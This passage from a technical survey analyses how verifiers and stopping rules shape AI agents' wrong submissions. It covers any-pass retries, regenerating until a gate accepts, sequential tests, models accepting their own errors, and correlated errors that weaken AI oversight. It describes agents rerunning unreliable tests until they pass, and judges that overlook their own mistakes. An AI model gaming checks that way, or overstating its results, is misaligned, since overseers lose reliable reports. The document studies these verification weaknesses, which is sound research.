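In the models so far, the number of checks is fixed in advance. In practice, an agent may rerun a failed test, ask a reviewer to look again, or replace its patch with a new one, and its stopping rule determines which verdicts count. With the same generator and verifier, different stopping rules can lead to very different numbers of wrong submissions.

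### Checking one candidate several times

Suppose an agent may check one candidate *k* times. Under an *any-pass* rule, it submits the candidate if at least one check passes, and under an *all-pass* rule, only if every check passes. Few people would choose the any-pass rule on purpose, but an agent follows it whenever it reruns an unreliable test until the test passes, or asks for a second review only after a rejection.

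If the verdicts are independent, a correct candidate passes the any-pass rule with probability 1 − (1 − *t*)^*k* and a wrong one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Under the all-pass rule, the cascade described earlier, the probabilities are *t*^*k* and *f*^*k*. The table applies these formulas to 100 correct and 100 wrong candidates, with *t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3 and three checks, and adds a majority vote for comparison.

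| Rule | Correct candidates accepted | Wrong candidates accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Any of three passes | 100 | 66 | 60% |
| At least two of three pass | 97 | 22 | 82% |
| All three pass | 73 | 3 | 96% |

The any-pass rule accepts ten more correct candidates and 36 more wrong ones. With enough checks it accepts everything, and precision falls to *p*. The all-pass rule accepts fewer wrong candidates but rejects 27 correct ones.

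Correlation between verdicts shrinks both effects. If the verdicts on wrong candidates have a correlation of ρ = 0.3 and *f* is distributed as in the cascade theory, any-pass precision is 65% and all-pass precision is 88%.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested a version of the all-pass rule on mathematical proofs. A model checked the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and any reported error led to rejection. On 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad problems, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of correct proofs (*t*) and about 34% of incorrect ones (*f*) with a single check. Under the all-pass rule, these rates fell to 85% and 18%. If half the proofs are correct, the change raises precision from 73% to 82%.

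Some of the apparent loss in *t* comes from grading errors. The researchers examined 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected but human graders had marked correct, and found that 10 contained critical errors the graders had missed. But for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections were baseless.

Majority voting made almost no difference in the same study. Iyengar (2026) shows in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a vote of *k* checks lowers precision if and only if it raises *f* by a larger factor than it raises *t*. This can happen when most checks accept most of the wrong candidates, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of program versions.

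Iyengar tested the condition on recorded verdicts from eight language models acting as judges, where each check consulted one of them at random. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one check to a majority of nine raised *f* from 0.507 to 0.534 and *t* from 0.931 to 0.955. The relative increase was slightly larger for *f*, so voting did not help. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same voting rule with the same judges did help, cutting *f* by a quarter and raising *t* by 7%.

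### Five passes in a row

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) applies an all-pass rule to problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A model writes a proof and tries to improve it. It then grades the proof, listing critical errors and gaps in the argument, and revises it in response. These steps repeat until the proof seems ready. The pipeline then runs the verifier five times and accepts the proof only if it passes every time. If serious problems persist through the revisions, the pipeline gives up on the proof. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure several times per problem, so the all-pass rule was part of a larger loop of retries.

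The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When the same models picked the best of 32 attempts, they scored between 21% and 38%. The pipeline also revises its proofs, so this comparison does not show how much the five passes contributed.

Huang and Yang did not measure *t* or *f*. They had the impression that the verifier seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. This is close to assuming that the runs are independent, but an error the model cannot detect would pass all five times. The temperature setting, which controls how much a model's output varies between runs, may also have made the verdicts more alike. Huang and Yang set it to 0.1 for two of the three models, while Huang, Tang and colleagues chose 1.0 to get more varied reviews.

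### Regenerating until a candidate passes

An agent can also discard a rejected candidate and generate new ones until one passes. If the new candidates come from the same generator, retrying does not change precision on a single task. But it lowers precision across many tasks, because the tasks that need many attempts are mostly the hard ones.

Suppose half of a set of tasks are easy, with a probability *p* = 0.9 that a candidate is correct, and half are hard, with *p* = 0.05. The gate accepts correct candidates with probability *t* = 0.9 and incorrect ones with probability *f* = 0.3, so it accepts 84% of candidates on easy tasks and 33% on hard ones. An agent with one attempt per task submits an answer on 58.5% of tasks, and 73% of those answers are correct. An agent that retries until the gate accepts a candidate submits an answer on every task, but only 55% are correct, and wrong submissions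 rise from 16% of tasks to 45%.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct submission | Tasks with a wrong submission | Precision | Precision of submissions made on the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 15.8% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 50.7% | 25.5% | 67% | 45% |
| 3 | 52.8% | 32.0% | 62% | 24% |
| 5 | 54.1% | 39.1% | 58% | 14% |
| No limit | 55.0% | 45.0% | 55% | – |

Almost all the extra wrong submissions come from hard tasks, which make up 81% of the tasks still open after one rejection. Each attempt at a hard task has a 4.5% chance of producing a correct candidate that passes and a 28.5% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so about six in seven accepted candidates are wrong. With a single attempt, two-thirds of the hard tasks end without a submission. With unlimited retrying, each of these tasks ends with a submission that is probably wrong.

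Iyengar's formula for a single task separates the two effects. If the agent may make up to *m* attempts and submits the first accepted candidate, then

P(correct submission) = precision × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*]

where precision is the gate's precision on that task and *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the chance that an attempt produces an accepted candidate. Only the second factor, the chance of submitting anything at all, depends on *m*. With one attempt, easy tasks dominate the average precision because they produce more acceptances. With unlimited attempts every task counts equally.

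Real tasks vary enough in difficulty for this to matter. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) analysed recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. One attempt solved 59.7% of the issues, and up to four attempts solved 70.0%. The success rate on the issues still unsolved fell to 16% on the second attempt, 7% on the third and 5% on the fourth, which is as low as on the hard tasks in the example. Huang used the benchmark's own tests to decide when to stop, so the analysis does not include false acceptances. An agent with an imperfect gate would have submitted patches for these increasingly difficult remaining issues.

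If μ is the average success rate among the tasks still open, each further failed attempt lowers it by Var(*p*)/(1 − μ), where *p* is a task's success rate and the variance is taken over those tasks. If the tasks were all equally hard, the variance would be zero and the average would not drop.

Forecasts that ignore differences in problem difficulty can be far too optimistic. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the older models in Iyengar's data, solves a competition problem 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten attempts, but it solves only 61% because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) reports a similar gap for USEagent, a software agent that solved 33.2% of issues in one attempt and 49.5% in five fresh attempts. If each attempt had an independent 33.2% chance of success, five attempts would solve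 86.7%.

The same paper proposes a second cause that applies when attempts are made within one conversation: what remains of a failed attempt may mislead the model. Its example is an agent whose success rate rose from 76.1% with one attempt to 81.2% with three, when three independent attempts would be expected to reach 98.6%. The paper's mathematical model matches this result almost perfectly, but only because one of its parameters was fitted to it. Variation in difficulty would explain the result just as well.

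Stricter checking makes retrying safer but requires more attempts. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) show that an agent that retries until a candidate passes all of *k* independent checks needs 1/(*pt*^*k* + (1 − *p*)*f*^*k*) attempts on average. In the example with easy and hard tasks, using three checks instead of one raises the precision of unlimited retrying from 55% to 79%. The average number of attempts rises from 2.1 to 8.8, and hard tasks take 16.

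### The limit on resampling

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that when the verifier is imperfect, a weak model's accuracy cannot exceed the precision of its accepted candidates, even with unlimited computing power. This is because more attempts do not make a passing candidate more likely to be correct. A cheap, weak model therefore cannot match an expensive one whose first attempt is correct more often than that, however many times it tries. The limit disappears if the verifier never accepts a wrong candidate (*f* = 0), as with a proof checker and a correct formal statement.

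They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, with each benchmark's original tests as the verifier. They then used much larger test suites for the same tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to judge which solutions were really correct. Most models produced 200 solutions per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that failed the larger suite. For several models, accepted solutions were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o.

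Most of the effect comes from a subset of tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted solutions were wrong. People wrote the tests used in the experiment, and Stroebl and colleagues left open what happens when a model writes them. The models are now old and the tasks small, so the measured gaps do not carry over to current agents, although the argument does not depend on those gaps.

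Iyengar later reported what looks like the opposite pattern on the same benchmark, HumanEval. Across 17 models, *f*, the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept, rose with the generator's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues measured a different quantity, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. That share can fall while *f* rises. Suppose the tests accept all correct solutions, a weak model is right 10% of the time with an *f* of 1.5%, and a strong model is right 87% of the time with an *f* of 31%. Then about 12% of the weak model's accepted solutions are wrong, compared with about 4% of the strong model's.

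If a verifier gives a score, adjusting its acceptance threshold can stop it from accepting a larger model's wrong answers more often than a smaller model's. Iyengar compared a larger and a smaller Llama model using 19 scoring models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When he set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did. This adjustment isn't possible with a test suite that only returns pass or fail.

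**When to stop trying.** If a wrong submission is no worse than none, an agent loses nothing by trying again. Iyengar's measure of success makes this assumption, so it never falls as attempts are added. Stroebl and colleagues instead gave a correct submission a value of 1, a wrong one a value of −*C*, and no submission a value of 0. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if any submission it produces has a probability above *C*/(1 + *C*) of being correct.

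In the example with easy and hard tasks, 73% of submissions from the first attempt are correct, compared with 45% from the second and 24% from the third. If a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, an attempt is worthwhile only when more than 50% of its submissions are correct, so the agent should stop after one attempt. If a wrong submission does a quarter as much harm, the threshold is 20% and three attempts are worthwhile. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%, which even the first attempt doesn't reach, so the agent should not submit anything.

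Stroebl and colleagues found similarly low limits in their data. They shuffled each task's 200 recorded solutions 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every possible limit on attempts. At *C* = 4, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined. At high enough values of *C*, it was zero. At low values, the best limit was much higher for the Code Llama models than for Llama-3.1-70B, whose accepted solutions quickly got worse with further attempts. They had no explanation for this difference.

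They also fitted a model to Llama 3.1 8B in which 58% of tasks are easy (*p* = 0.87) and the rest are hard (*p* = 0.13), with *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.25. The best limit is three attempts at *C* = 0.7, two at *C* = 1, one at *C* = 2 and none at *C* = 10. All these calculations treat computing as free, but in Huang's data each additional issue solved by a fourth attempt cost about $10, compared with $0.70 on the first.

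**Choosing the best score.** Many systems generate a fixed number of candidates and submit the one with the highest score. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) proves that the verifier's ROC curve, which plots *t* against *f* as the threshold varies, determines the accuracy of both this method and retrying until a score passes a threshold on a given task. Retrying is more accurate for the same amount of computing, but both methods approach the same accuracy as computing grows. Results from a few attempts generally can't predict that final accuracy, because it depends on the part of the ROC curve where the threshold is highest.

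In Iyengar's data, submitting the candidate answer with the highest combined score from a set of verifiers gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when judges accepted or rejected each answer. But on GPQA the same method reached only about 43%, which was lower than the accuracy from using a single judge's verdict.

How strict the gate should be also depends on how many attempts remain. In Iyengar's data on SWE-bench Verified, an agent that submitted its only patch unchecked solved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting only patches that a model rated above 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the gate rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's method for planning attempts used no gate with one attempt, a lenient gate with two, and a stricter gate with four or more. These choices also rest on the assumption that a wrong patch is no worse than no patch.

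### Errors over many steps

A long task gives an agent many chances to accept something wrong. Suppose it completes *n* steps, each behind its own gate, and each accepted step is wrong with probability *q*, which is one minus the precision of that gate. Then

P(at least one wrong step) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 2%, the chance of an error is 18% over 10 steps and 64% over 50.

This calculation assumes that *q* is the same at every step, provided all earlier steps were right. It concerns only the first error, so it still holds if one error makes later ones more likely. The result equals the chance that the whole task fails only if a single wrong step is enough to ruin the outcome and no later step corrects it. This may not hold in software, where some mistakes do no harm and a later test may expose an earlier mistake.

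If errors cluster in certain tasks, fewer tasks contain an error than the formula predicts. For example, if half of all tasks have *q* = 0 and the other half have *q* = 4%, the average is still 2%, but only 44% of 50-step tasks contain an error instead of 64%.

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations, each of which used the previous result. They had already measured an error rate of 4.9% per step, from which the formula predicts that 44.8% of chains will be entirely correct. The model got 51 of 100 chains right, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Error rates differed sharply between calculations, so the formula's assumption that every step has the same error rate was false, even though its overall forecast was good.

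Adding checks at each step helps a great deal if their errors are independent. With *p* = 0.9, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 at each step, one check leaves *q* at 3.6% and an 84% chance of an error somewhere in 50 steps. Two independent checks reduce that chance to 46%, three to 19% and four to 7%. Zhao and colleagues prove that, under such assumptions, the number of checks needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If some errors pass every check, however, *q* stays above some fixed level no matter how many checks are added, and a long enough task will almost certainly contain an error.

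In another of their experiments, the model solved chains of 16 competition problems, and a verifier accepted or rejected each answer before the next problem used it. All 70 chains were correct at every step, for a total of 1,120 steps without an error, so the error rate per step, *q*, was probably below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a 50-step task would still have a 14% chance of containing at least one error.

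An agent can also work through several steps before checking, and return to the last accepted point if the check fails. Frequent checks add work, while infrequent ones waste more work after an error. With a perfect verifier, the interval that minimizes total work is roughly √(c/p) steps, where c is the work one check takes, measured in steps, and p is the error rate per step. For the chains of calculations, Zhao and colleagues correctly predicted that the best intervals would be 4, 8 and 16 steps when a check took as much work as 1, 4 and 16 steps, respectively. Their verifier was a program that made no mistakes. An imperfect verifier would sometimes accept a wrong state, and returning to that state would not remove the error.

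### Sequential tests with guaranteed error rates

A verifier can score an agent's run after every step, instead of waiting for a finished candidate, so that the system can stop a run that is going badly. But if the system stops at the first bad score, repeated checking makes it more likely to discard a good run, just as repeated checking under the any-pass rule makes it more likely to accept a bad candidate. If a good run has a small chance of a bad score at each step, a long good run will probably get a bad score eventually.

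Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, address this with a sequential test, a statistical test that stays valid however often one looks at the data. After step *j*, it calculates

*M*_*j* = P(scores so far | the run will fail) / P(scores so far | the run will succeed)

and stops the run if *M*_*j* exceeds a threshold. A ratio of 20 means that the scores seen so far are 20 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

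If these probabilities were known exactly, the threshold would be simple to choose. Among runs that will succeed, the ratio starts at 1 and its average stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. A threshold of 20 would therefore wrongly stop at most 5% of successful runs, however long they were. In practice, the method has to estimate the ratio from past runs with known outcomes. To set the threshold, it therefore takes a separate group of successful runs, records the highest ratio each one reached, and chooses a value that few of them exceeded.

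With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of past runs, the test wrongly stops at most a share α of future successful runs. With α and δ both at 5%, setting the threshold alone requires at least 59 successful runs. The guarantee holds only if future runs come from the same distribution as the past ones, so a new model or a different mix of tasks requires new data.

Sadhuka and colleagues tried the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions, and false alarms stayed below the chosen limit on all of them. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, they set the limit at 40%, and the test stopped 31% of the successful runs and 78% of the failing ones. Stopping whenever the verifier's raw score fell below 0.4 stopped 84% of the failing runs, but also 60% of the successful ones.

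**False alarms and false acceptances.** A false alarm is the rejection of a run that would have succeeded, so limiting false alarms to α guarantees that *t* is at least 1 − α. It doesn't limit *f*, and so doesn't limit wrong submissions. A test that never stops a run has no false alarms, but it accepts every wrong result. On HotpotQA, the test let through 22% of the failing runs. At the rates measured there, precision is 76% if the agent is right half the time and 44% if it is right a fifth of the time.

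Sadhuka and colleagues point out that exchanging the two hypotheses limits missed failures instead. The test then approves a run when there is enough evidence that it will succeed, and the chance that it ever approves a failing run is at most α. This limits *f* even if the agent checks after every step and submits at the first approval. Setting the threshold now requires failed runs that resemble the agent's future failures.

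The limit also applies to each run separately. Suppose α is 5% and an agent cannot solve a task. If it starts again after every rejection, the chance that the test approves at least one of its first ten failed runs can be as high as 40%.

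## Tests of whether models accept their own errors

If a verifier shares the generator's blind spots, *f* should be higher when a model judges its own work than when it judges the work of others. Counting how many of its own errors a model accepts can't show that the blind spots are shared, because the model may be lenient toward all answers, or its wrong answers may be so plausible that any verifier would accept them.

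A crossed design tests whether a model is lenient toward its own errors or whether those errors are harder to spot. Researchers collect wrong answers from several models and have every model judge the same fixed set without being told which model wrote each one. Suppose model A accepts 75% of its own wrong answers and 50% of model B's. If model C shows the same difference, A's errors are harder to spot. If C accepts A's and B's errors equally often, A is more lenient toward its own. Researchers usually report the size of this effect as an odds ratio. In this example, the odds are 3 to 1 for A's own errors and 1 to 1 for B's, so the ratio is 3.

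### Six models judging one another's errors

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, used their VeriMap framework to run this test on six small open-weight models that take images and text as input. The models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model first judged its own answers in a fresh context, where it saw the image, the question and the proposed answer.

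On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Their balanced accuracy, the average of *t* and 1 − *f*, was about 55%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This implies that they accepted about 81% of their correct answers (*t* ≈ 0.81), so acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.15. If half of the answers are correct before the check, 53% of the accepted answers are correct.

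In the crossed test, each of the six models judged all 20,394 wrong answers, giving 122,364 verdicts. The analysis controlled for how lenient each verifier was overall, how plausible each generator's errors were, and differences between questions. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% of its own comparable errors at the lowest ratio and 90% at the highest.

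| Model | Share of own wrong answers accepted | Own-error odds ratio | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of own correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 3.17 | 14 | 13 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 5.38 | 36 | 10 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 2.37 | 6 | 13 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 8.53 | 13 | 14 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 2.32 | 19 | 5 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 4.36 | 18 | 8 |

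The last two columns come from a separate test of 1,200 answers, half of them correct. They show how much more often, in percentage points, a model accepts its own answers than other models' answers. The average is 17.6 points for wrong answers and 10.5 for correct ones, so much of the own-error effect is a general preference for the model's own answers. This preference raises *t* as well as *f*, so it lowers precision less than leniency toward errors alone would.

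Jin and colleagues conclude from the 7.1-point difference that general preference does not explain the whole effect. The difference is statistically significant, but much of it comes from Gemma-4, and without that model it would be about 3 points. In three of the six models, the preference was about as strong for correct answers as for wrong ones, or stronger.

### Why the models accept their own errors

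The models may accept a wrong answer because they have seen it, or because they would have given the same answer anyway. To test this, Jin and colleagues had each model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, 8.3% of the second attempts were correct. Hiding the first answer removes any pressure to agree with it, but the model still misreads the image in the same way. This points to a shared blind spot, although the crossed test alone can't distinguish that from other causes, such as a preference for a familiar writing style.

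Better access to the image did not help much either. When the researchers marked the relevant region, acceptance fell by 7.6 points for wrong answers and 6.4 points for correct ones, so the models were hardly better at telling them apart. In another test, the researchers asked which half of the image a marked region lay in. The models returned a correct verdict in 48% of cases without a coordinate for the region, 44% with the irrelevant coordinate, and 57% with the one that settled the question, which is a poor result when the prompt practically contains the answer.

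Part of the problem is that models are lenient toward any answer, whoever wrote it. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade et al., 2026) calls this *agreement bias* and reports it in more than 13 families of models that judged agents browsing the web, operating computers or controlling robots. In the paper's remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, the verifier describes what success should look like before it sees what the agent did, then judges the agent's work against that description. This improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points. It was also the best existing method in the medical experiment, but the models using it still accepted about 59% of wrong answers.

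### Checking one visible difference

Jin and colleagues propose a stricter procedure called MirageCheck, which re-examines only the answers that a first check has accepted. It uses the same model in fresh contexts throughout:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer.
2. From the two answers alone, without the image, the model writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them in the image.
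3. The model answers that question from the image without seeing either of the two answers.
4. The model reads this observation next to both answers, in random order, and picks the one it supports.

The original answer stays accepted only if the model picks it in the last step. The second answer is used to find a test and doesn't count as a vote.

The paper gives two different figures for the improvement over Self-Grounded Verification, although both should summarize the same 30 combinations of model and dataset. One is a reduction in *f* of 14.6 percentage points, and the other is a fall from 58.9% to 39.5%, or 19.4 points. Going by the smaller improvement, *f* falls from 0.71 with ordinary self-verification to 0.45 with MirageCheck, but *t* also falls, from about 0.81 to 0.64. If half of the answers are correct, precision rises only from 53% to 59%.

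MirageCheck needed about nine model calls per answer. To test whether the extra calls explained the gain, the researchers compared it with a majority vote of nine ordinary checks. The vote accepted 76% of the wrong answers, and MirageCheck accepted 56%. These figures come from only the 1,103 of 2,400 answers for which every method returned a verdict, so the exact gap is uncertain.

The researchers also used the verdicts to guide revision. A model answered a question, a fresh copy of it judged the answer, and the model tried again with the verdict and explanation, for up to five rounds. With ordinary self-verification, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong but accepted by the verifying copy, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

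With MirageCheck, average accuracy ended at 41.3%, about where it started. The procedure kept revision from lowering accuracy but did not make it raise accuracy. Its main effect was to reduce how often a wrong answer passed at some point in the five rounds, which matters for an agent that submits at the first pass. Among questions the model initially got wrong, the share with such a pass fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. The share rose in only three of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, all with MedGemma, which also had the largest own-error effect.

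**How far the results generalize.** The rates probably don't apply to coding agents. The six models are small and answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. They also had no easier way to check an answer than to look at the image again, whereas a coding agent can run the program. The medical tasks were unusually hard to verify even among image tasks. In a comparison of five models, *f* was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones. The own-error effect is more likely to carry over, since it appeared in all six models and does not depend on how lenient a model is overall. The studies of text models, some much larger, mostly suggest the same effect but control less carefully for other explanations.

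### The same error in a different place

Whether a model corrects an error can also depend on where the error appears in the conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one of the simplest examples, the problem is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. The model then continues without being told to check anything, and succeeds if it reaches the right answer.

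Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open-weight models that do not reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, to about 7%. The table shows average success rates.

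| Type of problem | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Error in own reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Competition problems | 62% | 20% | 50% |

The models could therefore correct most of these errors but did not do so unprompted. Tsui suggests this is because people rarely correct themselves in the written examples used to train such models. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, at most about a tenth of the examples had a sentence starting with a word like "wait" or "however". Models trained to reason, which are rewarded for a correct final answer regardless of how they reach it, had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B's average success rate was 12% in its ordinary mode, 88% with "Wait" and 84% in its reasoning mode.

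These results concern a different weakness from the one in the medical experiment. Tsui inserted the errors, so they were not mistakes the tested models were especially prone to make, and a model that can correct an error in the user's message has no blind spot for it in this report's sense. The experiment also had no review step. Some models often ended their reply without adding anything, which counted as a failure to correct. A prompt to review the answer may have much the same effect as "Wait", but it would not help with the medical errors, which most models repeated even when they started afresh.

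### Verification within and across model families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. The study covered 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and used nine sets of text problems.

The researchers measured the benefit by *verifier gain*, the precision of accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy *p*. If *p* = 0.5 and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (*t* = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.3), precision is 75% and the gain is 25 percentage points. Verifier gain predicts how much an agent improves by regenerating until an answer passes, and the prediction became more accurate as the researchers raised the limit from three attempts to ten.

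Self-verification brought the smallest gains, verification within a model family slightly larger ones, and verification across families the largest. Models that were better at solving the problems did not gain more from checking themselves. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. In two generations of Qwen models, additional training for reasoning also raised *f* and lowered the gain from self-verification, but increased the gain from verification across families.

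Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the written solutions of two models were. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when the solutions were more similar, both within and across model families. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

Two features of the comparison probably exaggerate the advantage of using a verifier from another family. First, the gain depends on *p*, and the same verifier adds 25 points at *p* = 0.5 but only 6 at *p* = 0.9. When a strong model judges other families, most of the answers come from weaker models, which have more room to improve. Second, strong reasoning models may have caught their simple errors before the check begins. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

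Zhou and colleagues found that the errors a strong model still makes are harder for any verifier to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, so the false acceptance rate *f* rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers in both cases, its acceptance roughly triples the odds that an answer from the weaker generator is correct, but raises the odds for the stronger one by only about 14%.

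The case studies suggest that weak models' errors are easier to detect because these models tend to contradict themselves, while strong models carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Problem difficulty mostly changed *t*, because verifiers rejected more correct answers on hard problems. It had no consistent effect on *f*.

A strong model that accepts many of its own errors may be no more lenient toward them than another verifier would be. The medical experiment's analysis distinguishes this case from one in which the model is more lenient toward its own errors, but the averages in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* do not.

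Self-verification is also weak when a model has to pick the best of several of its own attempts. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini write eight solutions to each of 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. At least one solution was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model selected a correct one on only 41.9%. Its selections achieved 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, compared with 43% for Gemini-3.5-flash.

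Jain also tried verifiers from another model family. A stronger one raised the share of correct selections by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. With 86 problems, these differences amount to three and two problems, so they are weak evidence about when an outside verifier helps. The evidence is better for the gap between having a correct answer and selecting it, which was 11 problems for GPT-5.4-mini. Jain's claim that this gap widens as models improve is based on a comparison of two models.

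### Agreement on wrong answers

A verifier from another model family helps less if the two families make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using several hundred models' recorded answers to multiple-choice questions. On the Helm leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

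Models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and architectures differed. This suggests that as models improve, they become less useful for checking one another's remaining errors.

But the agreement rate is not itself a false-acceptance rate. The connection is simplest for a verifier that solves the problem itself and accepts a candidate only if the two answers match. For such a verifier,

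*f* = P(verifier wrong | generator wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

Kim and colleagues measured the second factor, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If that rate is 60% and the verifier is wrong on a fifth of the questions that the generator gets wrong, then *f*, the share of the generator's errors that the verifier repeats, is 0.12. If the verifier is wrong on four-fifths of those questions, *f* is 0.48. A verifier can therefore be good despite a high agreement rate, provided it correctly answers most of the questions that the generator gets wrong.

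Most verifiers read the candidate answer before deciding, which further weakens the connection between the mistakes they make and the mistakes they accept. They may notice a mistake they would have made, or accept one they would not have made. In the medical experiment, Phi-4 checked a "yes" answer and a "no" answer to the same question separately, and accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. Data on which answers models choose for themselves cannot show this leniency.

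The random baseline is also too low a standard for independence. Some wrong options attract nearly everyone, so even models that share nothing but the question would agree more often than if they guessed at random. This is the difficulty effect from Eckhardt and Lee's model, applied to individual wrong answers.

Models sometimes agree on an answer that is marked wrong because the answer is right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on a large multiple-choice test and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, but they make up a larger share of a model's apparent errors as its real errors become fewer. They may therefore partly explain the findings that better models make more similar mistakes and that their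 errors are harder to detect.

**From similarity to verdicts.** Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come closer to measuring missed errors because they compare similarity with actual verdicts. Their measure of similarity, CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. It counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes into account how much probability each model gives to every option. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracies predict, and 1 means complete agreement.

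Nine models judged the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves. After adjusting for the judged models' accuracy, the correlations between similarity and score were weaker but still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. If their written answers were about as accurate, the judge must have accepted at least 51% of the smaller Qwen model's wrong answers and at least 33% of Llama's. These values of *f* are minimums because they assume the judge accepted every correct answer.

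The overall correlations are less direct evidence, because either a higher *t* or a higher *f* can raise the score. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which is consistent with the leaderboard data.

### Panels and pairs of different models

Correlated errors also limit what several verifiers can add together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the errors of two models was φ = 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

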